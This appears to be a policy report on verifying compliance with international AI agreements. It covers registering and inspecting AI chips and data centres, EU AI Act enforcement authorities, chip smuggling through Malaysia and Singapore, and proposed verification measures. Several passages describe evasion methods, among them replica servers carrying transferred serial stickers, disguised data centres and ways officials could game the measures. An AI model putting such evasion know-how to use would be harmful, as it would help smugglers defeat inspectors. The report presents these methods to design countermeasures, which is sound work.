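A large data centre is hard to build without leaving records, because it needs land, a grid connection and a lot of specialised equipment besides the chips. Suppliers' public statements and private documents can therefore reveal an undeclared one. Satellite images, including infrared ones, can also help to find it, especially if inspectors can then visit the suspected site. A small authority could search its own government's records but would probably need a foreign agency or a contractor to interpret the images.

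Developers are getting better at training one model across many small clusters of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that this makes hidden clusters harder to find. An authority that learns about chips only when somebody builds a large data centre would miss small clusters. The paper predicts that whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody checks, which track chips as they change hands, will remain effective.

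Electricity use is a convenient check on a declaration, since the grid company already has the figures. In an invented case, an operator declares 10,000 AI chips. Each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs 1.5 kilowatts at full load:

**10,000 × 1.5 kW = 15,000 kW, or 15 megawatts**

If the site regularly draws 24 megawatts, it has enough power for 16,000 chips, and the authority should ask about the other 6,000. The operator may have an innocent explanation, such as older equipment that wastes power. A low reading is weaker evidence, because some chips may be idle and the site may have its own generators.

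Import records may not distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones, because customs categories for computers and components are broad. The authority would need serial numbers or delivery records from the chip makers and server companies, most of which are abroad. An international body could collect these records and give each state the ones that concern it, much as the OPCW compares exporters' figures with importers'.

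Inspectors could help rule out hidden rooms of undeclared chips by checking that a building matches its plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Cameras could show whether anyone removed or tampered with declared chips. National officials could manage the visits and maintain the cameras after some training, but they would need engineers to tell them whether an unexplained cable or cooling pipe mattered.

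The hardest task is finding out what the chips have been doing, because chips training a prohibited model can look just like chips training a permitted one. Researchers have suggested that operators save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector would choose one interval, repeat that part of the training on trusted chips, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. A match would be evidence that the declared training took place, but the inspector would also need to know that no other chips were doing undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart say that many of the ideal verification methods are not yet technologically feasible. A small authority would be unwise to promise to judge such evidence alone, but it could seal equipment and keep records safe for an international team.

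Those records would also be worth stealing. A trained model may have cost a great deal to develop, and a thief can copy it onto a disk. Chemical inspectors already handle confidential business information, but few small authorities have protected files that a foreign intelligence service would try hard to steal. The authorities could reduce the risk by having inspectors examine sensitive material on the company's premises and take away only the result.

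Acting on a violation requires the least technical skill but may require the most independence. If a foreign company runs the country's largest data centre, a minister may not want to shut it down over a disputed log file. If the government is running a secret project, its own authority is unlikely to report it.

### How much to leave to national authorities

Researchers disagree about how much of this work national bodies should do. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify states instead of companies. National regulators would supervise AI developers, and the organisation would check that each state's oversight met its standards. They cited ICAO and FATF among their models. ICAO's results suggest that certification would have to test how regulators supervise companies as well as what laws each state has.

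Scher and Thiergart put more emphasis on access, arguing that physical inspections of data centres can often replace technical methods that aren't ready. Inspections are more suitable for rivals, who would have little reason to accept a host government's word about its own project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also includes inspections, but its concern about small clusters suggests that visiting known sites would not be enough. Its whistleblower programmes also depend on trust, since an employee of a state-backed laboratory might be afraid to report to an office of the same state.

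Under the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI products and models, national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, but only the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). If EU governments, many of them rich, leave these models to a central body, a small state receiving assistance has even more reason to seek outside help supervising them.

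The disagreement depends partly on which kind of state each paper describes. A country racing to build its own advanced AI has a strong motive to cheat, so other governments will want their own inspectors inside. A small country that rents land and power to a foreign data centre has less to hide. Its national authority could reasonably do most of the routine checks if international inspectors repeated some of them.

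### Naming authorities under the EU AI Act

Like the chemical treaty, the AI Act requires states to name national authorities. Each of the 27 EU states had to name at least two kinds by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on sale and can impose fines. A notifying authority appoints the bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale. Each state also needed a single point of contact.

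Most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the law, listed nine states with both authorities in June 2026, but the laws appointing them in Finland, Italy and Slovenia took effect after the deadline, so at most six states seem to have met it in full.

| Date | What the figure counts | States out of 27 |
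|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Contact points published by the Commission | 7 |
| March 2026 | Contact points published by the Commission | 8 |
| June 2026 | Both kinds of authority named | 9 |
| November 2026 | States not reported as late | 11 |

The first figure comes from Euronews (2025) and the second from Marcelin. The last comes from a Politico report relayed by the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος in *Ευρώπη* (2026). The report found that 16 states were late. Six had no authority, and ten had made only provisional decisions that still needed formal approval.

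The sources disagree about Hungary. The November report includes it among the six states with no authority, but the Future of Life Institute had counted it as complete in June because a government decree had named both. A contact point is easier to provide than a working authority. Latvia and Luxembourg had contact points in September 2025, but in June 2026 Latvia had only a report recommending which bodies to appoint, and Luxembourg had only a draft law.

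All 27 states have named the bodies that will protect fundamental rights under the Act. This count is as uninformative as the OPCW's count of national authorities. In June, Austria had 19 such bodies on the Commission's list but no market surveillance authority.

Less is known about what the authorities do. Ireland assigned market surveillance to 15 existing bodies, but that number doesn't show how many of their staff work on AI. The Act requires authorities to have adequate money and staff, and governments must report to the Commission on both. An evaluator would learn more from those reports than from a list of names. MLex's *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* mentions limited capacity among the difficulties national governments face in enforcing the law.

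The Commission's own work is better documented. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit for advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026. On 29 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some concerned safety and security, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of the content used to train their models. The requests are evidence of enforcement by the Commission, but not by any of the 27 states.

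A national authority might have no cases because it has had little to enforce so far. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives delays in setting up national authorities as one of the reasons. States that were slow to set up authorities therefore helped to delay the enforcement work that could be used to assess them.

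Some rules already apply, though. The Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, and its rules on labelling deepfakes and identifying chatbots followed in August 2026. In July, the Austrian Grüne (2026), an opposition party, complained that nobody in the country would be able to enforce the August rules. Austria was still among the states without an authority in November. A ban on apps that make non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) says that national authorities share enforcement with the AI Office.

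The European Commission can start legal proceedings against states that have not named a market surveillance authority, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. It has been slow to start similar proceedings under its rules on deforestation. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports proceedings against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over enforcement authorities they should have named by December 2023.

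### Chip controls in Malaysia and Singapore

Controls on AI chips are closer to the work a verification treaty would require, because officials have to find particular equipment and learn who is using it. In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced a permit requirement for exporting American high-performance AI chips or moving them through the country. The rule covers chips that leave, so the ministry can't use it alone to count how many are operating in Malaysia. An evaluator would also need the ministry's figures for refusals, seizures and prosecutions.

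A few months earlier, in February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore had charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about where servers would end up. The government said the servers had gone to Malaysia and might contain chips made by the American company Nvidia. Bringing charges is real enforcement, although it may not lead to convictions. These charges relied on ordinary fraud law, so someone who looked only for a special law on AI chips would have missed the case.

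In November 2026, Singapore joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration promising to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. VOA's list of signatories did not include Malaysia. The declaration gives an evaluator a reason to ask for Singapore's records.

The United States also tightened its own rules that month. It now requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres in other countries. Customs officers can't detect this use, because a customer can rent the chips from abroad without moving them. To detect it, the host state would have to know who the data centre's customers are and sometimes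 who owns those customers.

If the United States shared the number of chips it had licensed for delivery to a site, officials in the host state could compare it with the number the operator declared. Deliveries by companies exempt from licensing would not appear in that data, so officials would have to ask those companies for their records.

### What AI readiness indices measure

International indices of governments' readiness for AI usually measure the ability to use the technology or benefit from it. Three indices show what such scores can leave out: the 2024 edition of Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, and the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI.

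| Index | Indicators of strategies, laws or institutions | Nearest indicators of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights | A national AI strategy, data protection law and ethical principles | Online public services and general government effectiveness |
| International Monetary Fund | How well the legal system adapts to digital business | General government effectiveness |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Government frameworks, such as laws and policies | Government actions, scored separately |

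The indicators in the last column are useful background. A government that runs reliable online services may be better able to keep a register of data centres, and one with an effective civil service may be better at inspections. But these are predictions about what an AI authority could do. A country could improve its Oxford Insights score by publishing a strategy, even if it had nobody able to inspect a data centre.

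The Global Index on Responsible AI has the most useful design because it separates what governments have written from what they have done. But it covers much more than verification, including human rights and public participation. The government actions it includes can be training or public consultation, which are closer to the outputs of an assistance programme than to enforcement. A donor choosing which states to help could use any of these indices to learn about their general circumstances, but would have to ask each state's authority how many operators it had contacted and how many of their declarations it had checked.

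## Measures of a state's ability to verify AI activity

An evaluator must measure how much of a country's AI activity the authority knows about, as well as how well it checks that activity. An authority could contact every operator on its list and check every declaration it received, yet still miss a quarter of the country's AI chips because their owners never registered.

Published proposals mostly describe tools for verifying AI activity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that they focus more on preventing violations on monitored chips than on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. The measures below give more weight to tracking and finding chips, because inspectors can't check chips they don't know about.

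### Nine measures

In the last column, "published" means that some of the eight proposals include the underlying tool, and the number shows how many. Turning that tool into a percentage is new. "New" means that the measure does not come from a published proposal for AI. Some of these measures borrow from rules on chemical weapons, nuclear licensing and finance, and other people may have suggested similar ones.

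| Measure | Definition | Data source | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre coverage | Share of the large AI data centres on an independent list that also appear in the national register | Register, satellite images, permits, grid records | Published: satellite surveillance (6 of 8) |
| Chip registration | Share of imported AI chips that the authority can match to a registered owner and site | Suppliers' delivery records, register | Published: chip location registry (7 of 8) |
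| Chips in place | Share of serial numbers, sampled at random from the register, that inspectors find at the declared site | Inspection reports | Published: on-site inspectors (7 of 8) |
| Customers identified | Share of registered chips whose main user the authority knows and has confirmed | Operators' contracts, company registers | Published: identity checks by computing providers (2 of 8) |
| Access time | Median and longest number of days from a request to entry | Dated letters, visitor logs | New |
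| Discrepancies resolved | Share of mismatches that the authority explains with documents within 90 days | Case files | New |
| Detection rate | Share of planted discrepancies that the authority finds | The tester's sealed list | New |
| Staff retention | Share of trained staff still doing the work after two years | Attendance lists, payroll | New |
| Cases | Number opened and number concluded, by type and outcome | Case register, court records | New |

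Officials or companies could game all of these measures. The next table lists the most likely way to game each one and a check that would expose it.

| Measure | Who can check it | How someone could game it | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre coverage | Anyone with the register and the images | Register only the sites already on the public list | Search permits and grid connections in a few random districts |
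| Chip registration | Suppliers, exporting states, a treaty body | Leave awkward imports out of the total, or register chips to a shell company | Take the total from suppliers and confirm a sample of owners |
| Chips in place | Outside inspectors, suppliers' staff | Show inspectors replicas with copied labels | Draw the sample on the day and read numbers from running chips |
| Customers identified | An evaluator who can see contracts | Record a reseller as the user | Trace a sample to whoever runs the work |
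| Access time | Operators, a treaty body | Start the clock late, or visit only cooperative sites | Compare both sides' dates and let the evaluator choose sites |
| Discrepancies resolved | The trading partner, a treaty body | Close files without an explanation | Reopen a random sample |
| Detection rate | The state's audit office, the evaluator | Ask for easy tests, or leak the dates | Have another body write tests of unfamiliar types |
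| Staff retention | The donor, the evaluator | Keep the job titles but give people other work | Look for their names on recent inspection reports |
| Cases | Courts, prosecutors | Open many trivial cases | Record how many chips each case involves and read a sample |

### When the chip is there and when it only seems to be

At least one state has already been asked to match imports to sites. Malaysia's trade minister said the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrived there, according to a March report in Fortune (2025).

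The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, suggests how large a mismatch can be. According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to only about 86,000, or 63 percent, across Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips and data centres, lists the other 50,000 as allegedly diverted or missing, but it allows in its model for the possibility that none went to China. Some may have been in storage or in transit. A shortfall like this gives an authority reason to ask for delivery records, but it doesn't prove smuggling.

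Finding the right serial number on a server doesn't prove much either. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that three men helped send servers to China and had thousands of non-working replicas placed in warehouses to fool auditors. Before an inspection by the US Commerce Department, two people allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, then attached them to replicas. The alleged method is cheap, and any inspector should expect it. A power reading would not have exposed the replicas, because real servers in storage don't use electricity. The inspectors would have had to unpack some of the machines, switch them on and read their serial numbers electronically.

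Inspectors should also check a sample of numbers from the register against the chips, to find any that are missing, and a sample of numbers from the chips against the register, to find any that nobody declared. The sampling should be spread over many servers, since a thief is more likely to remove a whole server than a single chip.

Even when a chip is in the right place, the authority may not know what it is being used for. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives of data, intending to build AI models on servers there and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the matter. If the report is right, that data centre would have passed a check of serial numbers.

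Such use can be legal. In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that American export rules generally permitted Chinese customers to use chips in other countries, with some restrictions. The measure of customers identified therefore records only whether the authority knows who is using the chips. Whether the use is legal is a matter for an investigation.

### A fictional state

A hypothetical state has received three years of assistance. Suppliers' records show that it has imported 20,000 AI chips. Its largest data centre holds 12,000 of them and draws 18 megawatts. The other 8,000 are in smaller sites or unaccounted for.

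The state would score six out of six on a checklist of legal and administrative steps. Its law bans the training that the treaty prohibits, requires declarations, gives inspectors a right of entry and sets penalties, and the government has named an authority and a contact point. Its results on the nine measures are much more mixed.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Data centre coverage | 1 of 1 (100%) |
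| Chip registration | 15,000 of 20,000 (75%) |
| Chips in place | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| Customers identified | 9,000 of 15,000 chips (60%) |
| Access time | Median 6 days, longest 41 |
| Discrepancies resolved | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Detection rate | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Staff retention | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Cases | 3 opened, 1 concluded |

The 100 percent for data centres is the weakest evidence in the table of the state's ability to verify, because the independent list contains only one site, which was too obvious to miss. At 1.5 kilowatts each, the 5,000 unregistered chips would need 7.5 megawatts. Even if they were all in one building, the site would be too small for satellites to identify reliably.

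If the sample behind the 92 percent figure is representative, about 1,200 of the 15,000 registered chips are not where their owners said, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 700 to 1,900. Adding the 5,000 unregistered chips gives about 6,200 that the authority can't locate, or 31 percent of the total.

Combining registration with the detection rate gives a rough idea of how many violations the authority would find:

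**0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30, or 30 percent**

This estimate assumes that violations occur evenly across all 20,000 chips, that officials inspect every registered site, and that they find real violations as often as planted ones. It also depends on only ten tests. Finding four of ten planted violations is compatible with a true detection rate of about 12 to 74 percent, so the estimate could be anywhere from 9 to 55 percent.

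The true figure is probably below 30 percent, because all three assumptions are optimistic. A company that plans to break the rules has reason not to register its chips, so violations are likely to be concentrated among unregistered chips. Few authorities can visit every site. Someone hiding a real violation may also try harder than a tester does. The table shows the effect of changing the assumptions one after another, using invented values.

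| Assumption | Calculation | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread, every registered site inspected | 0.75 × 0.40 | 30% |
| Half of violations involve unregistered chips | 0.50 × 0.40 | 20% |
| Officials also inspect only 60% of registered sites | 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.40 | 12% |
| Real violations are also half as easy to find | 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.20 | 6% |

The total of 20,000 may also be too low, since suppliers' records leave out chips that were imported second-hand or smuggled in. If the country has 25,000 chips, the authority has registered 60 percent of them rather than 75 percent.

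Employees who report violations at sites the authority has never visited could raise the figure, and officials who choose sites by risk will do better than the average suggests. But a state would need very good informants to make up for all the other problems.

A donor can use the nine measures to work out what to pay for next, whereas the six out of six alone might lead them to conclude that the work was finished. If half of the violations involve unregistered chips, as in the second row of the table, registering every chip would raise the share of violations found from 20 to 40 percent. Doubling the detection rate would have the same effect, but registration may well be cheaper because suppliers already know where they delivered the chips.

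### Whether the independent estimates are good enough

Measuring data centre coverage and chip registration requires an outside estimate of the data centres and chips in the country. Public estimates are already useful for large data centres. Epoch AI lists 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Most are in the United States, but the fifth-largest, at 473 megawatts, is in Malaysia.

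Epoch AI's staff find data centers through news, permits and satellite images, then estimate their power from the number and size of the cooling units outside. About 80 percent of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. If the estimate is 20 megawatts, the true figure is usually between 14 and 28. That is precise enough to raise doubts about an operator who declares only half of its chips, but not about one who leaves out a tenth.

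Epoch AI estimates that the list covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. Sites below 100 megawatts are the most likely to be missing, and a small country's only data centre may well be one of them.

This incompleteness also biases the measure of coverage. If a national register contains nine of the ten sites on an independent list, it probably covers less than 90 percent of all sites, because sites missing from the list are less likely to be in the register. The authority is more likely to miss sites that are too small or secret for outside researchers to find.

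Researchers don't agree on the smallest data centre that satellites can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity). They rely on a classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be inside existing buildings without clear visual signs.

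The main clue that a building houses many AI chips is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Some large sites are also hard to recognise. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard building can house tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

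These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building is easier than putting it underwater or underground, because deliveries and staff coming and going look normal. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s are possible, though the larger ones would be hard to conceal.

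Even when analysts find a site, satellite images don't show them what is inside. The Federation's report cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who doubted in 2024 that such images could reveal the number of chips, their type or how much power they use. The report accepts that satellites can't see indoor hardware but defends them as a check on construction. Its case studies of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis found inconsistencies between company announcements and the activity visible in the images. An evaluator could similarly use images to question a declared opening date.

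Electricity records can't identify data centres by themselves, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a chemical plant. A large country has too many customers of that size to check, but a small country may have only a few dozen, and its authority could visit them all. Electricity records might therefore work better in many assisted states than in the countries that researchers usually study. They won't help find a site of 100 chips, whose load is similar to that of a medium-sized business.

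#### Estimates of chips

Researchers know more about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings that housed only 15 percent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that its figures describe ownership, not use, because most developers of advanced AI rent their chips.

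Estimates of global totals can change considerably when someone finds a mistake. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a correction of around 1 million H100-equivalents, about 5 percent of the estimated total. An error of that size makes little difference to a world total, but it is 50 times the number of chips in the fictional state.

Estimates of chip smuggling are even rougher. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Allegations in indictments and press reports add up to nearly 300,000. To estimate the total, the researchers assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling comes to light, a range based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on this detection rate, which nobody has measured.

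Other researchers have tried different sources, with similar limits:

- CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".
- C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.
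- A chart from the US Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI computing as lower bounds, because they include only systems that researchers have verified.

Customs records offer a more practical check for a single state. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The OPCW compares transfers in a similar way. Innocent causes such as transit cargo and broad customs codes could explain part of the gap, but Malaysian officials could ask the Chinese importers' suppliers for invoices, and an evaluator could check how many of the shipments the officials had explained.

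The public estimates can show that a register has missed a very large data centre, or that a country's import figures have a serious gap, but they are not precise enough to calculate a reliable percentage for a country with a few thousand chips. To calculate one, the evaluator needs delivery records from suppliers, with exporters' licences as a second source. The figures also need dates. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI, so a register that was nearly complete last year could have large gaps now.

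### Thresholds by exposure

Holding every state to the same standard would be wasteful, because donors could end up paying for chip inspectors in countries with no large data centres. The thresholds below are new and based on judgement, except for the 10-megawatt threshold, which is based on the limit of satellite detection. A treaty's own rules should replace them.

| Exposure | Which states | Reasonable minimum |
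|---|---|---|
| Low | No site above 10 megawatts and little trade in AI chips | A law, a contact point and a way to notice new construction |
| Medium | At least one site above 10 megawatts | 90% of chips registered, 95% of sampled chips in place, access within 3 days, at least 15 of 20 planted discrepancies found |
| High | A site above 100 megawatts, or a major trade route for chips | 98% registered, 99% in place, access within a day, all large customers identified, at least 27 of 30 planted discrepancies found |

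The numbers of planted tests were chosen for what the results can show about the true detection rate. Finding 15 of 20 means the rate is likely above 50 percent, and finding 27 of 30 means it is likely above about 73 percent.

The fictional state has medium exposure because of its 18-megawatt data centre. It falls short on registration, chips in place, access time and detection.

States with more chips need to register a higher percentage of them, because the number of chips that could be out of sight is what matters for a treaty. A country that has registered 95 percent of 1 million chips still has 50,000 unregistered, ten times as many as the fictional state. How many chips matter depends on the treaty. Under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), monitoring would begin at 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap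 and Barten's comparison. No satellite could find a group that small, so a state bound by such a rule would depend almost entirely on tracking chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart suggest starting with a central register of the main facilities in the chip supply chain.

For a state with low exposure, the third requirement matters most, because its exposure can rise. A large data centre takes months or years to build, so officials can find out about it early. The electricity company could notify the authority whenever a customer asks for more than 5 megawatts. Planning offices could do the same, and air-quality regulators usually hear about a data centre because its backup diesel generators need permits in many places. Once a year, somebody could look for newly cleared land on free satellite images, as Epoch AI's researchers do.

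An evaluator can test this arrangement with little effort by having a fictitious customer apply for a 12-megawatt connection, with the electricity company's consent, and recording whether the authority learns of the application and how many days that takes. If the authority does learn of it, the donor can wait for a real application and still have time to train inspectors before the building opens.

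A state with no data centres can still be on a route for smuggled chips, so its customs officers may need help before anyone else does. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport stopped 72 servers that had been declared as computer components and were intended for re-export, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The servers were worth $13 million, nearly as much as all 50 shipments that C4ADS traced over three years. Counting this seizure only as one case would understate its importance, so the count of cases should include the number of chips.

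### What happens when a score becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. A donor that ties next year's money to the nine measures should expect this even if the officials are honest.

The total is often the easiest number to change. The fictional state could raise its registration rate from 75 to 94 percent without registering any more chips, by deciding that 4,000 of its 20,000 imports were "not AI chips" and dividing the 15,000 registered chips by 16,000. The evaluator can prevent this by defining "AI chip" in advance and taking the total from suppliers.

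Good work can also lower a score. If the authority's officers discover another 3,000 chips that smugglers have brought in, the total rises to 23,000 and the registration rate falls from 75 to 65 percent until someone registers them. A donor that cuts funding in response will discourage the authority from looking for more. It would be better to report newly discovered chips separately in their first year and treat them as an achievement.

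Speed is another risky target. An official who has to resolve 90 percent of discrepancies in 90 days can meet the target by accepting the first explanation a company offers. Officials rewarded for faster access to sites may stop asking for access to the difficult ones. A target for concluded cases encourages officials to pursue small ones, much as FATF found with money-laundering convictions.

One remedy is to pair measures so that cheating on one worsens the result on the other. If an evaluator reopens ten closed discrepancies at random and finds that five have no supporting documents, the authority's published resolution rate should be halved. A high registration rate likewise means little if inspectors can't find the chips, so those two measures should be reported together. Combining all nine measures into a single score would undo this, because an authority could offset a poor detection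 rate with high staff retention.

The evaluator can also keep a few checks, such as some of the planted tests, outside the reward system. Or, at least in the first few years, donors could pay an authority for opening its files and allowing the tests, whatever the results. This gives the authority less incentive to improve quickly, but donors learn more from a reliable score, even a low one, than from a high score they have reason to doubt.

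### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Publishing results lets outsiders check them, and a government is more likely to fix a weakness that its neighbours can read about. But some of the published information would also help smugglers, thieves or a company's competitors.

| Publish | Share with the treaty body and donor | Keep within the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Totals and percentages for each measure, with dates and definitions | Results for individual sites | Lists of serial numbers |
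| Number of inspections, and the median and longest access times | Names of major customers | Dates and sites of future inspections |
| Number of planted tests and their combined results, after a delay | The content of past planted tests | Identities of informants |
| Concluded cases and their penalties | Progress of open cases | Evidence that could spoil a prosecution |

A published list of genuine serial numbers would help people put convincing labels on replicas. If the treaty body needs to check some of the numbers, it can do so on the authority's premises.

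The detection rate is the most difficult figure to publish. If the fictional state announces that it finds 40 percent of planted discrepancies, every company learns that cheating would probably go undetected. If it keeps the figure secret, its own parliament can't ask why the inspectors miss so much. GAO published the failures it found in American licensing, but only after the agencies had time to respond. An authority could similarly publish its results after a year, along with the changes it had made since. The treaty body should receive the results immediately.

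Publishing a national total can also reveal confidential information about a company. In the fictional state, one data centre has 12,000 of the 15,000 registered chips, so anyone who sees the total can guess the size of that company's operation. The authority could instead publish a range, such as 10,000 to 20,000. Keeping the site's location secret would achieve less, because an 18-megawatt data centre is visible from space and outside researchers may already have listed it.

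Detailed network records from a data centre might reveal a lot about how a company trains its models, while a monthly electricity total reveals little. The draft treaty would use both. Scher and Thiergart recommend pointing cameras at the chips, which also keeps most of the staff's work out of the footage. An authority without secure storage could start with electricity totals and serial-number checks, and leave the network records on the company's premises until it has some.
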